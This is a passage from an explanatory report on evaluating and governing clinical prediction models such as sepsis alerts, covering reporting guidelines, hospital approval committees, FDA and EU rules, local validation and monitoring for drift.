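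A model can be useful even when outsiders know little about how it works. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is proprietary and was often inaccurate, but it did well in the MetroHealth trial. No one could have predicted that result by applying TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI, because it depended on how staff responded to the alerts.

### How well studies follow the guidelines

Reviews of published studies find large gaps in reporting, though overall scores vary widely. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) scored 53 studies of covid-19 models in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* covers oesophageal cancer, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* covers people with cancer. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues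 (2024) provide the main figures for randomised trials of AI in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*.

| Subject | Studies | Checklist | Average or median share of items reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, machine learning | 22 | TRIPOD+AI | 28% |
| Covid-19, conventional statistics | 31 | TRIPOD (2015) | 38% |
| Treatment of oesophageal cancer | 30 | TRIPOD+AI | 65% |
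| Sexual health in cancer | 28 | TRIPOD+AI | 60% |
| Randomised trials of AI | 65 | CONSORT-AI | 90% |

Partheniadis and colleagues judged the machine-learning papers against a longer checklist that was published in 2024, although 94% of the 53 studies came out in 2020 or 2021. The top two rows therefore do not show that machine-learning researchers are more careless.

The poorly reported items are more informative than the totals, and many of them concern use at the bedside. Of the oesophageal cancer studies, 17% addressed fairness and 23% provided code. The sexual health studies reported an average of 23% of the usability items. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, a review of 50 studies, found that none met all the usability criteria or discussed sample size, and about half gave no information on missing data.

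Measured adherence to a reporting guideline can depend heavily on how reviewers score it. One CONSORT-AI item covers how a trial handled poor or missing input data. Martindale and colleagues found that 63% of trials met it, while Ko and colleagues found that none of 72 trial reports did. Martindale and colleagues counted "not applicable" as meeting the item, whereas Ko and colleagues excluded those reports and required a satisfactory answer to every one of several detailed questions. Ko and colleagues also studied generative AI, mostly chatbots, for which poor input is harder to define.

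The two reviews agree much more closely on how often authors stated the algorithm's version. They did so in only 20% of the trials in the earlier review and 23% of the reports in the later one. This omission is serious for products that change every few months.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, provides a standard scoring form with 136 elements and fixed rules to make scores more comparable. Reviews also differ in how they rate risk of bias. In *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, a review of kidney injury in sepsis, Wu and colleagues rated a domain as high risk if the answer to any question was negative, although Moons and colleagues advise against this automatic rule. They also rated the applicability of the analysis, which isn't part of the tool, and rated all seven models as high concern. Readers should therefore check how each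 review reached its ratings before comparing them.

It is harder to establish whether the guidelines improve reporting. Tr reports that mentioned CONSORT-AI covered a median of 96% of its items, compared with 84% for those that mentioned no guideline. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) found that 12.2% of 3,967 papers citing TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI shared their code. TRIPOD+AI has an item on code that the older TRIPOD checklist lacks. Among papers from 2025, 29.7% of those citing TRIPOD+AI shared their code, compared with 11.8% of those citing TRIPOD. The new item may have helped, but researchers who already share code may also be quicker to adopt a new guideline.

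Shared code is often hard to reuse. Of the 380 code repositories that Sounack and colleagues could examine, 38% listed the other software the code needs, and 4% included tests of the code.

### Criticisms and replies

One complaint is that there are too many checklists. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 guidelines and counted 220 distinct items. TRIPOD alone now has several related checklists, as EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* shows. Researchers testing a language model at several hospitals might have to consult TRIPOD-LLM, TRIPOD-Cluster (for data from several centres) and eventually TRIPOD-Code.

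Even specialists can confuse reporting guidelines with tools for judging studies. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline. It also criticises PROBAST+AI for not clearly presenting the options for managing a health condition, which the tool is not meant to do.

Defenders of the current guidelines can reply that most studies need only one main checklist, and that TRIPOD+AI replaced an older one. This is a fair answer for a typical study that builds or tests a single model, but less so for authors whose work falls under several guidelines. Hospitals have an easier job because they can start with the few items that affect bedside use.

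Another criticism of reporting checklists is that authors can complete them without thinking. Software makes this easier. *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out a study and write the report. The report template follows TRIPOD+AI item by item, supplies a ready-made sentence for studies without patient involvement, and ends with a box for confirming that the report addresses every applicable item. This process could make a weak study look thorough.

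Software can't yet reliably catch the problem either. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three language models gave the same 20 trials average compliance scores of 81%, 64% and 55%. Newer models may agree more closely, but some items are hard to judge. When Sounack and colleagues used a language model to assess shared code, it matched the human reviewers perfectly on whether a "read me" file existed, but less well on whether the documentation was adequate.

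The best reply to the charge of box-ticking is that reviewers can check a specific entry more easily than an omission. Collins (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, points out that a paper is often the only tangible evidence that a study took place. A reviewer can challenge the threshold, the definition of sepsis and the number of patients without a lactate result if the paper includes them.

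Journals could do more to get authors to use the checklists. Only three of the 52 journals in Martindale and colleagues' review required or recommended CONSORT-AI. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* reserves the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable, and 57% of its papers in Sounack and colleagues' review shared code, though the journal may also attract authors who would have shared their code anyway.

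The hardest criticism to answer is that proprietary models can be used in practice with incomplete documentation. Lu and colleagues checked the documentation of 12 models from one vendor that were already in use, and the median model's documentation included 39% of the items requested by reporting guidelines. At least half of the documents could have included more information about reliability, including external validation, and about fairness. TRIPOD+AI does not solve this problem, because authors can meet its item on reporting the full model by stating that the model is proprietary.

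Outsiders can test a closed model without access to its formula by comparing its stored scores with patients' outcomes, as hospitals have done with both versions of Epic's sepsis alert. Such a test can reveal poor calibration or late warnings, but it is much less useful for explaining them. If a score jumps just after a doctor orders antibiotics, researchers need to know whether the order is one of the model's inputs, and only the vendor may be able to tell them. A hospital should ask for the list of inputs, the definition of the outcome and the results by patient group before it signs a contract, when the vendor has more reason to answer.

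## Approving a model for use and reviewing the approval

In most hospitals, a committee decides whether to approve a new model. Its members may have only an hour to discuss it and can't read every study, so they rely on a short file of evidence. They should also agree in advance on what would make them change their decision, because the patients, software and staff habits will all change after the launch.

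### The evidence file

For a sepsis alert, the file could be as short as this:

| Question | What the committee should see |
|---|---|
| What will staff do when the alert goes off? | The action, who will take it, and which other work will give way |
| Which version is this? | The version number, the inputs, the definition of sepsis, and any changes since the published studies |
| How accurate is it elsewhere? | AUROC, calibration and PPV from hospitals with no tie to the developer, with the number of sepsis cases |
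| How accurate is it here? | The same figures from local records and a silent trial, by ward and patient group |
| Does it tell staff anything new? | The share of correct alerts that came before the first treatment order |
| Do patients do better? | Impact studies, with the version and the response they tested, or the word "none" |
| Who can switch it off? | A name, a deputy, and the date on which the approval lapses |

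The word "none" matters because vendors can easily fill the gap with an accuracy study under the heading "clinical validation".

Much of this information has to come from the vendor, and American hospitals will soon lose the legal requirement that helps them get it. Since January 2025, federal rules have required certified record systems to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offer. These include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), to reduce the burden on developers. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that the rule ends both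 the 31 attributes and a duty to manage the tools' risks on December 28, 2026.

According to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the page on the proposal, ONC planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. It removed only 14, but it kept its plan to drop the attributes, partly because clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. As some public comments argued, clinicians' low use was beside the point because the main readers were the people who buy and approve software. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, required the attributes for any clinical AI tool a centre was considering. A hospital can still get them by writing them into the contract and asking for them again with every update.

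### Who decides, and what they can decide

The committee needs a doctor and a nurse from the wards that will get the alerts, a statistician, someone who runs the record system, the patient safety lead and at least one patient. Whoever built or championed the model should present it and leave before the vote.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports who is responsible for evaluating predictive models in the American hospitals that use them. In 2024, 66% of these hospitals had a dedicated committee or task force, 60% held department leaders accountable, and 41% held IT staff accountable. Three-quarters named more than one group. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where the staff who use a model, a risk team and internal auditors each check it. The comparison holds only if the groups have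 different jobs. If four groups all have a general duty to monitor the sepsis alert, each may assume that another is doing it.

The committee can give one of four answers:

- **Reject.** This suits a model with a fault that more data won't cure, such as an alert that nobody has time to answer.
- **Silent trial.** The model has done well elsewhere, but nobody knows how accurate it is on local patients.
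- **Limited use.** The silent trial met its conditions, and the open question is how staff will respond. A few wards switch the alert on, with an end date and other wards for comparison.
- **Full use with conditions.** An impact study, here or at a similar hospital with the same response to alerts, found a benefit. The conditions include a fixed version, a named owner and written triggers for stopping.

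Approval should lapse on the review date unless the committee renews it. Otherwise an alert can stay on for years because nobody has a reason to bring it up. Some of the organisations still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in 2025 may have had good reasons, but probably not all of them had reconsidered whether to keep using it.

### One alert, two committees

Suppose two hospitals are considering the same sepsis alert. It has an AUROC of 0.82 and a PPV of 13%, and nobody has tested its effect on patients. Each hospital would get 1,876 alerts a year, 246 of them for patients with sepsis. Both committees accept up to 19 needless visits for each case found earlier, so at least one visit in 20 has to find a case earlier.

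At the first hospital, patients with sepsis typically wait three hours for antibiotics. A review of old charts suggests that staff had not yet recognised half of the 246 cases when the alert would have gone off. About 123 visits, or one in 15, would therefore be useful, and the committee approves limited use on four wards.

At the second hospital, most patients with sepsis get antibiotics within an hour, and staff had already recognised 80% of the flagged cases. The alert would be useful in only about 49 visits, or one in 38, so this committee rejects it.

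Both decisions are reasonable, and each committee would probably have made the opposite decision at the other hospital. The committees read the same published evidence and made the same value judgement, but a local fact differed between their hospitals. Neither the AUROC nor the PPV measures that fact, but a chart review or silent trial can estimate it.

Members of the first committee could still disagree among themselves. If the review covered 40 flagged cases and staff had missed 20 of them, the true share of unrecognised cases could be from about 35% to 65%. Between one visit in 22 and one in 12 would then be useful, so a cautious member could fairly ask to review more charts before deciding. Another might worry that once the alert is on, nobody will find out whether it helps.

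That second worry is a better argument for a careful launch than for refusal. A hospital that refuses the model will know no more about it in a year, but running the launch as a stepped-wedge trial will give it a comparison. Switching the model on everywhere on the same day would be hard to defend, since the hospital would get all the false alerts and learn very little from them.

### Asking for more evidence when mistakes are worse

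A committee should decide whether to require a randomised trial of a model by considering the consequences of the model's errors. Requiring a trial every time would prevent almost all approvals, while a committee that never required one would eventually approve something dangerous.

| Use of the prediction | What an error can do | Evidence to ask for before full use |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast tomorrow's demand for beds | Leave a shift with too many or too few nurses | Accuracy on local records |
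| Send a nurse to a patient who may have sepsis | Waste a visit, or reassure staff falsely when no alert appears | External and local validation, a silent trial, and limited use with a comparison |
| Start antibiotics without waiting for a doctor | Cause side effects in patients who had no infection | A randomised trial that counts harms as well as benefits |
| Withhold intensive care from patients with a poor outlook | Kill someone who would have survived | Estimates of survival with and without treatment, and a trial of the policy |

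The FDA is considering a similar scheme for generative AI and published a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework that classifies devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports using both criteria to set expectations for evidence. The same criteria work for prediction models. A model that starts antibiotics without a doctor's review needs more evidence than one that prompts a nurse's visit, because no one would be there to catch a mistake.

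A third consideration is whether anyone would notice the error. A nurse who makes a needless visit knows within minutes. But if a hospital withholds treatment because a model wrongly predicted death, the patient may die as a result, and monitoring would then count the prediction as correct. Evidence for this kind of use is therefore needed before the model is approved.

Waiting for evidence can also do harm. On the invented figures used earlier, an alert that works prevents about 2.2 deaths a year, so a hospital that waited five years for a trial would have about 11 deaths it could have prevented. If the alert doesn't work, the same wait saves staff more than 2,300 hours of visits. Limited use with a comparison is attractive because it shortens the wait without committing the whole hospital to an alert that may not work.

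### What clearance shows

A vendor may cite FDA clearance when asked for evidence about its model. To get clearance, most manufacturers show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the US market, called the predicate. For a prediction model, that usually requires an accuracy study in the intended patients. Clearance is useful evidence that a regulator has examined the claims and the manufacturer's controls, but a hospital can't infer from it how accurate the model will be on its own wards or whether patients will live longer.

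Lunde (2026), in *PLOS Digital Health*, tried to count how many cleared devices had stronger evidence. Lunde searched for trials and papers matching each AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial with posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Assessed on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

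Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and many had small and uniform groups of patients.

Lunde's counts are probably too low. Lunde took the devices from the FDA's database and a catalogue run by American radiologists, then looked for trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and papers on PubMed. That search can miss a trial listed in another country's registry, or one that a university ran before a company gave the product its present name. But even if Lunde found only a tenth of the trials with patient outcomes, the true number would be 30, about 2% of the devices.

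The low share is also less alarming for the many AI devices that measure or sort medical images. Software that measures the width of a blood vessel, for example, doesn't need a mortality trial. The low share is more troubling for devices whose whole purpose is to change treatment, but the abstract doesn't count the two groups separately.

For a hospital, the bigger limitation is that the analysis covered only cleared devices. Many of the models in hospital record systems never go through clearance, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so they are not among the 1,357. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 80% of hospitals that used predictive models had at least one from the company that supplied their record system.

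### The rules in December 2026

Under a 2016 US law, decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations to consider, rather than a specific instruction or diagnosis.
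4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency decides whether such software is a device. The transcript of a briefing that March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), indicates that software is a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alerts a professional, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision too urgent for the user to check the software's reasoning. FDA's concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. People under time pressure may follow bad advice, or fail to act because they received no alert.

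An alert for general deterioration that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is also a device, because the FDA treats hourly readings as a pattern. Routine vital signs taken at separate visits usually don't count as a pattern.

The guidance is more relaxed about slower decisions. If software gives a single risk score, a single score is clinically appropriate, and the other conditions hold, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A score for long-term heart risk can qualify, but the same score for the next 24 hours doesn't, because the doctor has too little time to consider its basis. (FDA staff added that a 24-hour horizon does not always rule software out.)

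FDA guidance describes the agency's thinking but is not legally binding, so a hospital can't assume that a sepsis alert on the market has clearance. It should ask the vendor for the clearance number or a written explanation of why the product doesn't need one. If the vendor's explanation is that doctors have plenty of time to review the alert's reasoning, the vendor should also have to explain how that fits with the purpose of a sepsis alert, which is to prompt quick action.

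More changes are likely. FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices, described in the first section, is still a draft, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to finalise it over the coming year. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (RAPS) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic hospitals build for themselves. Gottlieb argues that these models need some oversight, but should not be regulated like commercial devices.

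In the European Union, medical AI falls under two sets of rules. The device regulation of 2017 places software in a higher risk class when its errors could cause death or serious harm. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, and manufacturers had disputed whether these should apply to medical devices. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 that they will, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

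The same agreement postpones the high-risk duties for medical devices until August 2, 2028. MedTech Europe, an industry body, expected formal adoption in July 2026, according to its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The European Commission's health department has also proposed removing medical devices from the high-risk rules. That proposal was still under negotiation in the spring, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. A European hospital buying a sepsis alert now should therefore check its certificate under the device regulation and settle in the contract who will pay for compliance with the AI Act in 2028.

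### How many hospitals test their own models

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, used a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals to measure how many check their predictive models. About 65% of the hospitals used such models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, MedTech Dive reports. Wealthier hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them.

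Chang and colleagues report much higher figures from the same survey.

| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |

The 2023 figures for "all or most" are close to those of Nong and colleagues, so the two analyses probably differ mainly in whether they count a hospital as testing its models when it tested only a few of them. By either measure, hospitals tested their models more thoroughly in 2024.

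Neither analysis can show how good the tests were. The person answering was typically the chief information officer, and "evaluated for accuracy" could mean anything from a quick look at a vendor's dashboard to a six-month silent trial. About half the hospitals responded in 2024. Of the responding hospitals that used models, 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy and 21% did not know about bias, which in practice is much the same as not having checked.

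### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose in *All models are local* that hospitals use "recurring local validation" instead of external validation as the main test of a model. Each hospital would test the model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it to local patients, and then keep testing it for as long as it is in use.

Youssef and colleagues base their argument partly on the inputs that clinical models use. A lactate level reflects a patient's biology, but whether anyone ordered the test depends on how a particular hospital works. They call the second kind "operational inputs" and see no reason why a model that relies on them should transfer to another hospital. They would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They conclude that external validation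 is insufficient and "may not even be necessary".

The results for version 2 of Epic's model support the first half of that conclusion, because four health systems needed very different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity. The second half goes too far for several reasons.

External test results help a hospital choose which model to test locally. Good results at ten other hospitals are a sensible reason to spend six months on a silent trial, and poor results are a reason not to run one. External testers may also have no stake in the result, whereas the local team may have spent a year preparing for the launch.

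A more basic problem for small hospitals is that they see too few cases to estimate calibration precisely. By the rough calculation given earlier, a precise estimate requires about 400 cases of sepsis. The illustrative hospital sees that many in a year, but one a tenth of its size would need ten years, and by then the model and the patients would have changed. Small hospitals therefore need to pool their data or use evidence from similar hospitals.

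Local data used to adjust a model cannot also provide an independent test of the adjusted model, which is why the Toronto kidney team ran a second silent trial. A hospital that retunes its model every quarter would need new test data each time.

External validation is best used first, to help a hospital decide whether a model deserves a trial. Local validation then helps it decide whether to start using the model and whether to keep using it. Youssef and colleagues are right that local validation has had too little attention. But even if monthly checks showed that the model was perfectly accurate locally, they would not show that patients benefit from its use.

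### When a useful alert seems to get worse

The gradual loss of accuracy after launch is called drift. It can come from changes in the patients or their care, or from a broken data link. Monitoring should catch all of these, but a successful model can also appear to drift, because its predictions look wrong when clinicians act on them and prevent the predicted outcomes.

Suppose the figures used earlier describe an alert for general deterioration, where the outcome is death or an emergency transfer to intensive care. Before launch, the model flags 246 of the 410 patients who deteriorate. The table compares two scenarios for the year after launch.

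| | Flagged and deteriorated | Missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 246 | 164 | 60% | 13% |
| Staff act on alerts and prevent 50 cases | 196 | 164 | 54% | 10% |
| A data fault makes the model miss 50 more cases | 196 | 214 | 48% | 11% |

Sensitivity and PPV both fall in each case. A hospital with a rule to stop the alert if sensitivity drops below 55% would stop it in the year the alert prevented 50 emergencies.

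The number of missed cases helps to distinguish prevention from a data fault. Prevention leaves it at 164 and lowers the total number of cases, while the data fault raises it to 214 and leaves the total at 410. Both numbers vary with the season and the mix of patients, so this is only a clue. A sepsis alert can also raise its own recorded accuracy, because the orders it prompts can count towards the definition of sepsis.

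A cleaner method is to hide the alerts for a small random share of patients and measure accuracy only in that group, since nobody has acted on their scores. But if the hospital hides 10% of its alerts, it will see only about 41 cases a year in that group, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Many hospitals using the same version could pool these patients to get a useful estimate, and the vendor or a national body should organize this.

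### Triggers for recalibrating, pausing or withdrawing

Any trigger has to allow for chance. If the model's true sensitivity stayed at 60%, a hospital with about 34 cases a month would still measure it below the rule's 55% limit in about one in four monthly checks, one in six quarterly checks and one in 50 annual checks. Accuracy is therefore a poor early warning at a single hospital.

Counts of alerts and missing scores give faster warnings because these events are much more frequent. At 1,876 alerts a year, the hospital expects 36 a week, and a week with 60 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. The limits in the next table are invented.

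| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of a day's scores are late or missing, or a week brings more than 60 alerts | Pause the alert until someone finds the cause |
| A patient comes to serious harm after staff relied on a low score | Pause it on the affected wards and review the case |
| The vendor changes the model or its inputs | Keep the old version and run the new one silently beside it |
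| The ratio of observed to expected cases is below 0.8 or above 1.25 for two quarters in a row, with a steady AUROC | Recalibrate, after checking whether the alert itself has prevented cases |
| Sensitivity is below 55% over a full year, and missed cases have risen | Retrain the model or withdraw it |
| Fewer than one visit in 20 is useful at the annual review, or treatment is no faster than on wards without the alert | Withdraw it |

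Recalibration is the mildest of these remedies. Suppose the average predicted risk has risen to 5.5%, but only 4.1% of patients have the outcome. Subtracting about 0.3 from every patient's log-odds roughly corrects the average and lowers a predicted risk of 10% to 7.6%. The ranking of patients does not change, but fewer of them reach the alert threshold.

Recalibrating a model to match a rarer outcome is a problem if the outcome became rarer because nurses were answering the model's alerts. Recalibration would lower the scores of patients who are safe only because nurses visit them, and the visits would stop. The hospital should base the correction on patients whose alerts were hidden, if it has enough of them. Otherwise, it should investigate why the risk fell before changing anything.

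Pausing an alert is risky because, after a year of live use, some nurses will treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, and they may keep doing so when the alert is off. The hospital has to tell every ward immediately and replace the alert. A three-sign rule like the one in the SCREEN trial needs no model and can start the same day.

For the annual review, the committee should get the original evidence file with a new column for what happened. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to log overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took, and those records belong in the new column. If the first hospital's committee expected one useful visit in 15 and got one in 40, it has good reason to change its decision, even if the AUROC is still 0.82.
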